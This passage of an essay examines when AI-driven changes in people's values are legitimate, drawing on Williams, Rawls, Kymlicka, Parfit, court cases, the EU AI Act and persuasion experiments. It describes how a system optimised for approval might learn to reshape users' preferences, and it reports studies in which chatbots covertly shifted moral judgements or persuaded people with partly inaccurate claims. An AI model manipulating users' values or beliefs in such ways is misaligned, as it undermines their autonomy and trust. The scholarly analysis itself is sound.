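Many people think a change of values is legitimate if those who went through it endorse it after thinking about it. On this view, they know what their own lives are like, and nobody else has a better claim to judge those lives.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give this idea a mathematical form as a constraint on AI systems. Let *τ* (tau) stand for everything that happens between a person and a system over some period, and *θ* (theta) for the person's preferences at the end of it. The constraint is

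D(τ; θ) ≤ ε

where *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by those final preferences, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. The weakness is that the system has helped to produce *θ*. Suppose that a person's original preferences would give a dissatisfaction of 8 out of 10, their final preferences give 1, and the limit is 2. The system passes, and it could have passed simply by making the person easier to please. Kanwal and Tran see the danger and add other constraints, including limits on manipulation. Endorsement therefore needs help from some rule about which endorsements count.

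The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a rule for when people's acceptance of power helps justify it. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) begins by distinguishing ruling people from merely overpowering them. If A coerces B and claims that B would be wrong to fight back, A is claiming more than superior strength, and so owes B a justification. A state makes this claim over all its subjects, so it owes each of them a justification. Whether they accept it matters, but under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, their acceptance does not count if the power being justified produced it.

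The principle rests on the same reasoning that makes a witness's word poor evidence of their own honesty. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, traces this reasoning through Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). In Williams's book, people ask whether they can check their instructors' authority without already trusting the instructors. If they discover that they accept a moral claim only because someone's power made them accept it, they no longer have a reason to accept it.

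Williams's principle handles the Norwegian case well. By the middle of the twentieth century, many Sámi had come to share the majority's contempt for Sámi culture, and an official could have cited their opinion in support of the policy. Williams thinks the principle is easy to apply when people accept racist justifications that demean them, and the Norwegian case is nearly as easy.

Eastern Germany is a harder case because many people there now regard the unbelief that their communist government promoted as their own view. The state certainly had a large part in producing that acceptance. But since 1990 people there have had open churches, a free press and often religious relatives in the west, so they can check what their teachers told them. Someone who learns how the government pressured young people, thinks about it, and still sees no reason to believe in God is not relying on the government's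 word.

Williams admitted that the difficulty is deciding what power has "produced" in the relevant sense. Read broadly, the principle would discount nearly everything, because past power has shaped nearly all convictions. Williams says much the same about political convictions, and denies that this is a reason to give them up. A narrower reading, on which people's acceptance fails if they would withdraw it after learning how they came by it, seems more defensible. Surveys can provide evidence about whether people would do so but cannot answer the question directly, because those circumstances may never arise.

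Aytac objects that the principle identifies bad reasoning but does not reliably identify domination. People may accept a state's claims because they identify with its rulers, and they may identify with them because of how the state treats others. For example, a Turkish speaker's pride in the nation may depend partly on the suppression of Kurdish. The principle discounts this person's acceptance because the state's power produced it, even though the state has not coerced them. Aytac concludes that a theory of state legitimacy should filter out only acceptance that rests on domination. That may be right for a theory about when a state dominates its subjects, but the Turkish speaker's approval is still poor evidence that a campaign was justified, even without coercion.

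The same point helps extend the principle from coercive state power, which Williams wrote about, to chatbots, which people use voluntarily. If a source has taught people to trust it, the fact that they chose to use it doesn't make their trust any better evidence that it is trustworthy.

### Liberal limits on what a state may promote

The American philosopher John Rawls asked what a state may promote when its citizens disagree about how to live. A *comprehensive doctrine*, in Rawls's vocabulary, covers what is valuable in life and what sort of person to be, as well as politics. Catholicism is one, and so is Marxism. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argues roughly as follows:

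1. Where people have basic rights and liberties, they will go on holding different comprehensive doctrines.
2. So a state could keep everyone agreed on a single doctrine only by using its power oppressively.
3. A lasting democracy needs the free and willing support of most politically active citizens.
4. So a democracy should base its institutions on principles of justice that people with different doctrines can each support for their own reasons.

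Rawls applies this to liberal doctrines too. A state that set out to make everyone value autonomy as Kant did, or individuality as John Stuart Mill did, would also be promoting a doctrine many citizens do not share.

The Soviet Union is a good test, because its government tried to replace many doctrines with one, and most people who answered the 1937 census question on religion still called themselves believers. That supports the claim that agreement on one doctrine requires oppression, and suggests that even oppression may not be enough. But Rawls presents the claim as common sense drawn from history, and no past technology could talk to each citizen privately for years. If gentle persuasion could bring nearly everyone to one doctrine without threats, the second step of the argument would fail. Rawls would still have some grounds for concern, because he adds that any widely shared doctrine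 tends to become "oppressive and stifling", but he says little about why.

Language fits Rawls's model less easily. A state can do without an official religion, but its courts and schools have to use some language. Kymlicka concludes in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* that the culturally neutral state is a myth, even in the United States. American governments drew state boundaries and timed the admission of new states so that English speakers would be a majority in each one. They also require children, and most immigrants who want citizenship, to learn English. Switzerland is perhaps the only western democracy he knows of that never seriously tried to spread a single language and set of institutions across its territory. AI developers face a similar problem because a model has no neutral default either.

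Kymlicka asks which forms of nation-building are fair. He accepts some, because a common language can help people find work, support a welfare state and govern themselves together. But he argues that the state has to show that its policies do not wrong minorities. It may not expel people or strip them of citizenship. National minorities, groups that had a complete society on their own land before a larger state absorbed them, should have the same tools as the majority, such as control over schools and official languages. The state can reasonably expect immigrants to integrate, but it owes them time, help and institutions that respect their practices as much as the majority's. Kymlicka's *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) adds that a state may give its institutions a national character but may not force that identity on people who do not share it.

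Under these conditions, Ohio could fairly require the children of German immigrants to learn English, but could not fairly forbid private schools to teach them German as well. American states often combined the two policies. Norway's policy violated the conditions more completely, because it treated a people with its own homeland as if they had no claim to any institutions in their own language.

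Singapore is a poor fit for a theory about fairness between groups, because the state moved the majority itself towards Mandarin, and no rival group of Mandarin speakers gained at its expense. Such a theory gives little reason to object, although many grandparents lost the ability to talk with their grandchildren. In *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, Callan notes that the later version of Kymlicka's theory sorts minority rights into self-government for national minorities and integration for immigrants. Callan judges that this version solved some problems but created others. Kymlicka himself says he has no complete theory of permissible nation-building.

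Liberals also disagree about what freedom to leave a group requires. According to Kymlicka, Joseph Raz would support a minority culture only if its members can really leave, which requires knowing the alternatives and having the skills to succeed elsewhere. Chandran Kukathas thinks a legal right to leave is enough. Susan Moller Okin thinks even Raz asks too little, because a woman brought up to believe that she could not manage alone may be unable to use her right. The same disagreement arises about leaving a state's schools or a company's product. Permission to leave is enough on Kukathas's view, but Okin's also requires us to ask how years of schooling or use have affected a person's ability to leave.

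### Whether better values justify the means

The outcome view judges a change of values by its results rather than by the procedure that produced it. It starts from the claim that some values are better than others. For example, it is better to think that girls should learn to read than to think that they should not. If what finally matters is how well people live and treat one another, then a campaign that leaves a population with better values is justified, provided that the improvement outweighs the suffering the campaign caused. The view is appealing because it takes seriously the people whom the old values harmed.

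The Soviet unveiling campaign in Uzbekistan shows both the strength and the difficulty of the outcome view. A defender of this view has to weigh the schooling, paid work and freedom that women gained against the killings of women who had unveiled, and estimate what would have happened without the campaign. If the campaign delayed a local reform by making it look foreign, it would be illegitimate even on the outcome view.

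Even if we had all the facts, we would still have to decide whose values to use in judging the result. The change would usually be bad by the old values and good by the new ones. We could appeal to values that stand above both, but Thomassen did that too when he defended Norwegianisation as progress for the Sámi. Nearly everyone who has run such a campaign has believed that their own values were better.

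Some changes of values can still be improvements. Williams suggests that a claim of improvement needs a theory of error, which is an account of why people believed the old view although it was false. We can give one for racial hierarchy, because it rested on false factual claims that it suited the people at the top to believe. There is no such account for speaking Sámi, because speaking a language is not a mistake. So the outcome view is strongest when a campaign corrects errors that people can check for themselves, and those campaigns also have the least need for force.

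A change that improves people's values may still be brought about illegitimately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Political Legitimacy* describes how Philip Pettit distinguishes justice from legitimacy. A state is just if the social order it imposes promotes freedom from domination for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. On this view, a state can impose a just social order illegitimately.

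A careful defender of the outcome view can accept much of this. Officials who were sure they were improving people have often been wrong, so the best results may come from rules that forbid officials to act on such certainty. In practice, the defender would support many of the same safeguards as Ammann or Rawls, but would disagree with them in the rare case where officials could be nearly certain that breaking the rules would do more good.

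### When every nudge is harmless

So far the examples have been campaigns with laws, dates and officials. Gradual influence may have none of these. A defender of it could argue:

1. Each nudge does no harm.
2. The person accepts each nudge freely.
3. If every step in a series is harmless and freely accepted, so is the whole series.
4. So nobody has done anything wrong.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason to reject the third step. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim wired to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain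 noticeably worse.

Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, at least if the person knows that enough others are doing the same. Shelly Kagan (2011) replied that some of the turns must make a noticeable difference to the victim, since otherwise the pain could never become severe. On either view, the torturers cannot excuse themselves by saying that each did very little.

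Unlike Parfit's victims, Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" (1990) agrees to each step. This person wears a device with a thousand settings above zero, each delivering slightly more electric current than the one before. Once a week they may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but they can never move back down. They can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each offer looks good and they accept it. Eventually they are in such pain that they would give back all the money to return to zero. They would have refused the whole series of steps if it had been offered as a single choice.

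Turkey's language reform moved in steps nearly as small. Nobody would have thought it a great loss to give up the "foreign" words listed in one day's newspaper, yet within about thirty years young people could no longer follow Atatürk's 1927 speech unaided. The reformers were at least open about their goal, so people could judge the whole reform as well as each day's words. Without that openness, a person's agreement to each step is very little evidence that they would have agreed to the result.

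The self-torturer ends up wishing they had stopped, but a person whose values have shifted in a thousand small steps may be content with the result. Each step also partly shapes the person who judges the next, so Williams's doubt about acceptance grows as the steps accumulate. Asking people only at the end would miss this. It would be better to describe the likely total change to them near the start, ask whether they accept it, and ask again along the way.

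The number of agents also matters. Parfit's problem arises in full when thousands of separate advertisers, writers and parents each contribute a little, perhaps without knowing it. The case is much less puzzling when one company or government supplies all the nudges, because it is then in the position of the original torturer, who turned the same switch a thousand times and could hardly claim that each turn was a separate matter.

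### Wrongs to a person and wrongs to a group

Gradual change can also leave every individual unharmed, or even better off, while a shared way of life disappears. Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs anyone. In the older form of the dispute, as Kymlicka describes it, liberal individualists hold that a community matters only because of what it does for its members, so if they no longer find a practice worth keeping, the community has no separate interest in preserving it. Communitarians reply that communities shape individuals in the first place, and often deny that a community's interests can be reduced to those of its members.

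We don't have to settle that dispute to see how a group can lose something through free choices. Suppose that 1,000 families speak Hokkien, and that each would gain 5 points of well-being by bringing up its children in Mandarin. Each family that switches costs every other family 0.01 points, because there is one household fewer to talk to. These numbers are invented, and they assume that families who switch still care about Hokkien. If *n* families switch, each of them ends up with

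5 − 0.01(n − 1)

Whatever the others do, a family gains 5 points by switching away from Hokkien. But once more than about 500 families have switched, even they are worse off than if nobody had. If all the families switch, each ends up about 5 points worse off than if none had. Every family chose freely and no single switch did noticeable damage, yet all of them would have preferred to keep Hokkien if they could have decided together.

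Individualists can count the disappearance of a shared way of life as a loss, because individuals suffer it. It is less clear that anyone has wronged them. A Hokkien speaker, for example, has no right to make the neighbours keep speaking Hokkien for company. But a government that organises a switch to another language acts on all the families at once, and could have asked them all together. So the loss may be a wrong when somebody steers people towards it, even if nobody would be at fault had it happened through drift.

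The sum changes if the children grow up caring nothing for Hokkien. The loss of 0.01 falls to zero for them, and the same change becomes a gain of 5 points each. Judging the change by the old values and by the new ones gives opposite answers, as it does for the outcome view. Communitarians can say that something valuable has gone even if nobody misses it. Individualists have to say either that the loss ended with the last people who felt it, or that the children lost an option they might have valued. Charles Taylor's work draws on both traditions. According to Kymlicka, it defends cultural recognition partly because recognition supports individual freedom and partly because a group's survival has value in itself.

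### Where the theories agree and disagree

All of these theories allow some kinds of influence, such as schools, persuasion and common languages, so none implies that a change is illegitimate merely because somebody intended it. The table applies the theories to cases whose facts are fairly clear.

| Case | Steering and correction | Later endorsement | Williams's test | Rawls and Kymlicka | Outcome view |
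|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegianisation of the Sámi | Illegitimate | Illegitimate to many, though few objected in 1950 | Past acceptance does not count | Illegitimate | Probably illegitimate |
| Turkey's alphabet, for Turkish speakers | Illegitimate in 1928, less so after 1950 | Legitimate | Acceptance by people who knew both scripts counts most | Largely permissible | Probably legitimate |
| Speak Mandarin in Singapore | Mixed, since adults had more choice than children | Mixed | Uncertain | Hard to classify | Depends on the worth of what was lost |
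| Secularisation in eastern Germany | Illegitimate before 1989 | Legitimate to most | Acceptance counts for more since 1990 | Illegitimate | Depends on whether unbelief is better |

The theories come closest to agreeing that Norway's assimilation of the Sámi was illegitimate, though for different reasons. Sámi families could not correct the policy, the policy itself produced the shame that was mistaken for acceptance, and a national majority denied a minority the institutions it kept for itself. The judgment is less secure on the outcome view, because it would change if equal citizenship turned out to be worth more than everything the Sámi lost.

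The theories disagree most sharply about eastern Germany. A woman whose parents sent her to the secular ceremony in 1965 because they wanted her to have a university place might today be glad that she grew up without religion. If legitimacy depends on her considered view, the change was legitimate, at least for her. A follower of Rawls would say it was illegitimate even though she is glad, because the state used young people's prospects to press one view of life on them. Williams's principle concerns only how much weight her gladness deserves as evidence.

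The definition of legitimacy used here follows Williams on that question, because it excludes standards that the influence produced. Under this definition, her approval counts to the extent that she could have come to a different view. The definition leaves open how much a person's later approval can make up for pressure that was wrong at the time. Two people who agree on every fact about how a slow, pleasant and well-received change of values came about will judge it very differently if one thinks later approval can fully make up for that pressure and the other thinks it can't make up for any of it.

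## What the law already forbids and requires

Judges have had to decide cases of this kind even though philosophers still disagree about them. Their rulings, along with treaties and statutes, show what limits societies have been willing to set and enforce. A law is still weak evidence of legitimacy, because illegitimate policies, such as Norway's rules on land sales, have also been law. It is better evidence when it restrains the government that made it, as constitutions and human rights treaties do.

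### Limits on what states may teach

In May 1920 Robert Meyer, a teacher at a Lutheran school in Nebraska, used a book of Bible stories to teach a ten-year-old boy to read German. A 1919 state law made this a crime. The law, one of the school language bans that followed the First World War, required schools to teach only in English and barred children from studying a modern foreign language until they had passed the eighth grade. Nebraska's lawyers argued that the language a child learns first remains "the language of his heart", and that the state wanted this language to be English.

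In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the teacher's conviction because it objected to the state's method, not its aim. The Court wrote that a state may "go very far" to improve its citizens and that the wish for a people with shared ideals was easy to understand, but that "a desirable end cannot be promoted by prohibited means". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in companion cases decided with *Meyer*, also considered a common language a proper aim, but thought the ban might be a reasonable way to achieve it.

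Under the ruling, Nebraska could still require every school to teach in English, but it could not stop a child from learning German as well. In effect, the Court allowed additive change and rejected this instance of subtractive change. The Court also said Nebraska had shown no adequate reason for the law in peacetime, which leaves open what a state might do in an emergency.

Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a voter-approved Oregon law that required nearly all children between eight and sixteen to attend public school. The Court denied that a state has any general power to "standardize its children" by making them learn only from public teachers. States could still inspect private schools, insist on subjects essential to good citizenship and require teachers to be of "patriotic disposition". *Pierce* therefore protects the option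 to leave state schools and the survival of rival sources of teaching, but it does little for children who stay.

In the leading European case, *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), three Christian couples challenged the compulsory sex education that Denmark had introduced in its state schools in the early 1970s. The material was spread across other subjects, so parents could not withdraw their children from it, and the couples complained that this violated their right to have the state respect their convictions. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one. It reasoned that almost every school subject has some philosophical side, so schools could hardly function if parents could veto all such content. A state may therefore teach material with moral implications if it does so "in an objective, critical and pluralistic manner", but it may not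 "pursue an aim of indoctrination".

Denmark's lessons had a moral purpose, since the government wanted fewer unplanned births, abortions and venereal infections. The Court accepted this because the lessons did not promote a particular kind of sexual behaviour and left parents free to give their own advice. It also gave some weight to Denmark's heavily subsidised private schools. The dissenting judge, Alfred Verdross, replied that the treaty requires states to respect parents' convictions and does not limit that duty to cases of indoctrination. He considered the biology of reproduction morally neutral, but thought that teaching children about sexual practices always affects their consciences, however objective the teacher is. Parents who object would also need enough like-minded families to open a private school, and the money to send their children there.

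American law has recently moved closer to Verdross's view. In 2022 a school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender themes for young children. It first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, then stopped within a year. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that religious parents were entitled to advance notice and an opt-out while their lawsuit continued. The majority found that the books put psychological "pressure to conform" on children, although nobody required them to declare a belief. It also rejected the argument that unhappy parents could pay for a private school or teach at home. The dissenting justices considered exposure to ideas a normal part of public education and feared that schools could not cope with the opt-outs.

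*Mahmoud* matters for gradual influence because it treats stories and a teacher's approval as a possible burden on freedom. But the decision protects religious parents, and its remedy works only if someone can say in advance which book the class will read. Nobody can give such notice of a slight tendency across thousands of chatbot answers. The European test is based on the state's aim and the manner of teaching, so an unintended bias might pass, at least if the teaching looked balanced. Both courts were also judging governments. The US Constitution generally does not restrain private companies, and the European Convention binds them only indirectly, through states' duties to protect people.

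### Why the Genocide Convention leaves out cultural genocide

These rulings protect individuals and families. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, wanted the law to protect groups as well. He meant more by the word than mass killing, because he thought an occupier could also destroy a nation by attacking its language, churches and schools and imposing the occupier's way of life. In 1947 he helped the UN Secretariat prepare the first draft of a genocide convention. The draft included cultural genocide, with examples such as banning a group's language even in private, destroying its books and monuments, and forcibly transferring its children to another group.

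On 25 October 1948, the legal committee of the UN General Assembly voted 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions, to leave cultural genocide out of the Genocide Convention. Some delegates thought the idea too vague for criminal law, or feared that governments would refuse to ratify the treaty. Others said human rights law was the right place to protect minority cultures. Denmark's delegate thought that covering both gas chambers and the closing of libraries in one convention showed no sense of proportion. Brazil's delegate was more worried that minorities would use the clause to oppose normal assimilation in new countries.

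Norway, Sweden, Canada, the United States and Turkey all voted to leave cultural genocide out of the Genocide Convention, and minorities in several of these countries might have brought that charge against their own governments. The Soviet Union voted to keep it in, only a decade after its police had shot tens of thousands of clergy and believers. The vote is a poor guide to which governments respected minorities, and it doesn't show that the majority thought destroying a culture was acceptable. The convention did keep one item from the list of cultural acts, so forcibly transferring a group's children to another group counts as genocide if the intent is to destroy the group.

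Lemkin wanted to outlaw the planned and violent destruction of a culture, but not every loss of one. His notes for an unfinished history of genocide distinguished such destruction from gradual change, in which a culture adapts to new circumstances and borrows from others. The UN Secretariat's commentary on the 1947 draft of the Genocide Convention similarly reserved the term "cultural genocide" for "drastic methods" that aimed at the "rapid and complete disappearance" of a group's cultural life. It excluded forced assimilation by moderate coercion, such as refusing to allow schools or newspapers in a minority's language.

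Lemkin's distinction combines two questions, whether change is slow and whether somebody planned it. It works well for slow borrowing and sudden attacks, but it doesn't clearly cover change that is both slow and planned, such as Norwegianisation. Much of Norwegianisation relied on pay rises, staff appointments and land rules, so it might have fallen outside even the clause that Norway voted against. Slow steering through AI would fall into the same gap. Unplanned drift is even further from genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group.

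Sixty years later, in 2007, the United Nations adopted a declaration with broader wording for Indigenous peoples. Article 8 gives them the right not to suffer forced assimilation and calls on states to prevent and provide redress for any action with the "aim or effect" of depriving them of "their cultural values or ethnic identities". The word "effect" means that nobody has to prove intent, and "any action" could include a company's. If a chatbot led Sámi teenagers to give up Sámi values, the wording could apply even if its developer had not intended this. But the declaration is not a binding treaty, it covers only Indigenous peoples, and a court would still have to decide whether the teenagers had been deprived of their values or had changed their minds.

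### Freedom of thought

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, protects everyone's freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 18 forbids "coercion which would impair" a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. Governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but they may not restrict the freedom to hold them, even in an emergency. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

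The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 1993 that coercion includes policies that restrict access to education, medical care or jobs in order to change people's beliefs. On this reading, East Germany coerced young people when it denied university places to those who refused the secular ceremony. A chatbot that is equally polite to everyone and withholds nothing from those who disagree with it is not coercing anyone in this sense.

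Freedom of thought might still cover more than coercion. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that it includes protection against "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts. This comes closest to a legal right against illegitimate value change. But courts have rarely decided a case on freedom of thought alone, and the proposal doesn't settle which alterations are impermissible. Advertisers, preachers and friends all alter people's thoughts, so judges would need a theory like Ammann's or Williams's to decide which alterations violate the right.

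### The European ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whoever is behind the manipulation, and companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold. The guidelines show how the Commission understands the ban, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively, as *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains.

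To see how the conditions work, suppose a chatbot with 100 million users in Europe tends to describe duties to one's parents as optional. Over several years, this moves its users' average view by 0.02 standard deviations. If half of them used to agree that grown children owe their parents obedience, about 49.2% now do. That is about 800,000 fewer people, but nobody could say which ones changed their minds because of the chatbot.

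Someone must have placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it. A commercial chatbot meets this condition easily.

The system must also use one of the listed techniques, and it is uncertain whether gradual influence would qualify. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of the influence, including its effects on how they form values and opinions. A slight tendency in millions of answers might fit that description, although the Commission's examples are mostly hidden images and sounds. A system can also manipulate people without anyone intending it to, because it can learn to do so from its training data or because manipulation earns higher ratings from users. But the Commission would not count manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely harm. A chatbot that learned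 to win approval by changing what users want would be easier to bring under the ban than one that repeated the most common views in its training text.

The third condition is harder to meet. The technique must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, and they must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission requires a substantial impact and excludes "minor influence". In the invented case, the average user can think about family duties nearly as well as before. Someone might visit their parents less often as a result, but an authority would have to connect that decision to the chatbot, and the user's friends, employer and favourite television series would be equally plausible causes.

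Finally, significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. The main types of harm the guidelines list are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A change of values is not among them. Wider harm to society can make the listed harms worse. People who come to value family duty less may be lonelier in old age, or they may be freer and happier. An authority that called the change itself harmful would be taking sides on how people should live, which Rawls thought a democratic state should avoid.

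Under the Commission's guidelines, scale, cumulative effects and lasting or irreversible consequences all count towards the seriousness of a harm, but individual effects should also be "material and significant in each case". If both statements hold, the ban can cover small influences that add up within one person, such as a companion app that gradually makes a lonely user dependent on it, but is unlikely to cover an influence that stays tiny for each person and becomes large only across a population. The ban would therefore cover Parfit's torturers, because each of their victims ends up in severe pain, but probably not the developer of the hypothetical chatbot.

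The heavy fines are one reason to keep the ban this narrow. Another is that, without a requirement of serious harm to individuals, it might cover advertising, religious apps and public health advice. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge the information for themselves. Official examples concern much cruder cases than gradual change. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, mentions chatbots that promote self-harm or incite violence, and systems that impersonate someone.

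This year's changes to the AI Act left the ban on manipulation in place. EU lawmakers adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems but cancelled nothing already in force. They also added two prohibitions to the existing eight. The new prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect gradual influence.

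A voluntary EU code of practice does consider whole populations. The Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers of the most capable general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act. The code lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that developers should assess, which includes the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. A developer that signs the code therefore has to consider large-scale steering before any individual has suffered significant harm. But "strategic" suggests that somebody or something is pursuing a goal, so the code may not cover undirected drift.

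### Rules on a model's values in China and the United States

China directly regulates the values in AI models. Seven government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services that took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires companies that offer such services to the public in China to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. It also bans content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

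A 2024 technical document turned these principles into tests, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it checks a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot comply simply by making its model avoid politics.

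The Chinese government states these aims openly, as governments running the coercive campaigns usually did. But users can't see the test questions or how a company adjusted its model to pass, and they have little chance to contest the result. The rules also apply to every public service, so it is hard to find a domestic chatbot with a different outlook. A school system run this way would fail the *Kjeldsen* requirement that teaching be critical and pluralistic, though China is not subject to the European Court. None of this shows how far Chinese chatbots change people's values. The tests measure a model's answers, and people may ignore those answers, as many Soviet citizens ignored lectures on atheism.

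In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. They should also be ideologically neutral, so developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Contracts for language models must now include terms on both principles, and vendors must supply documentation and a way for users to report problems.

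A defender of the order can argue that a government should not use public money to spread an ideology that its officials and citizens can't see in the product. The exception for visible judgments fits this argument, since it lets a vendor meet part of the requirement by being open. But the order's example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", a set of ideas associated mainly with the president's opponents. Critics reply that singling out one side's ideas is itself steering. Kymlicka's point about languages applies here too, since people disagree about which answers on race and sex are neutral.

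The order does not apply to models that companies sell to the public, but a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers, so the government's purchasing rules could also affect the answers everyone else receives. A direct rule for the public market would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that a government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled how far this protects a chatbot's answers. If it protects them fully, American law would prevent the government from steering the public through private models, but would also make it harder for legislators to stop a company from doing the same.

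## Experiments on whether AI can shift attitudes and values

Rules against manipulative AI matter only if AI can change what people think, and researchers can test this directly. They randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, then compare the two groups' answers. Because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, a clear difference afterwards must come from the chatbot. Natural experiments only approximate this comparison. But chatbot experiments are short. Researchers usually measure a chatbot's effect within minutes, while the French school law had seventy years to change how villagers spoke.

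### One conversation about politics

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average, although participants only had to complete two turns to be paid. Reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 moved people's ratings by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10.5. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

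How developers refined a model after its initial training mattered more than its size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, so tailoring arguments to individuals seems to matter much less than many people fear. The researchers also improved a small open model by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The small model then matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which suggests that an organisation doesn't need a huge budget to build a persuasive chatbot.

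Models persuaded people most when they filled the conversation with factual claims. The most persuasive combination of methods produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation and, among people who initially disagreed, shifted views by 26 points, but 30% of those claims were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. This makes it hard to judge whether such influence is legitimate, because giving people evidence is usually the most respectable way to change their minds, but hardly anyone could check 22 claims in nine minutes.

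*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20. In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted participants' views by about 19 points and Grok 4 by about 12, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between.

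The comparison favours the chatbots, because the median conversation contained more than 600 words from the model and probably took much longer than the video. Chen and colleagues also did not confirm that facts matter most for persuasion. Telling the models to rely on information had worked best in the British experiments, but in this study it made Claude and Grok more persuasive and the GPT models less persuasive, with no difference on average.

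### Moral judgements

The political experiments all measured attitudes, but a judgement that an act is immoral comes closer to a value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each one for five minutes with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating. After rating the other four, they talked to a neutral chatbot about unrelated topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again straight after the chat, and 47 participants did so once more about two weeks later.

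The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Ratings that it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had rated an act low enough for this. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats.

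This design is weak because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Unusually high or low answers tend to be followed by more moderate ones even if nobody intervenes. A person whose settled view of nepotism is a 6 might answer 8 on a day when a friend has just lost a promotion, and 6 two weeks later. This is called *regression to the mean*, and here it would look the same as persuasion. The average for the neutral chats can't rule it out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel each other out.

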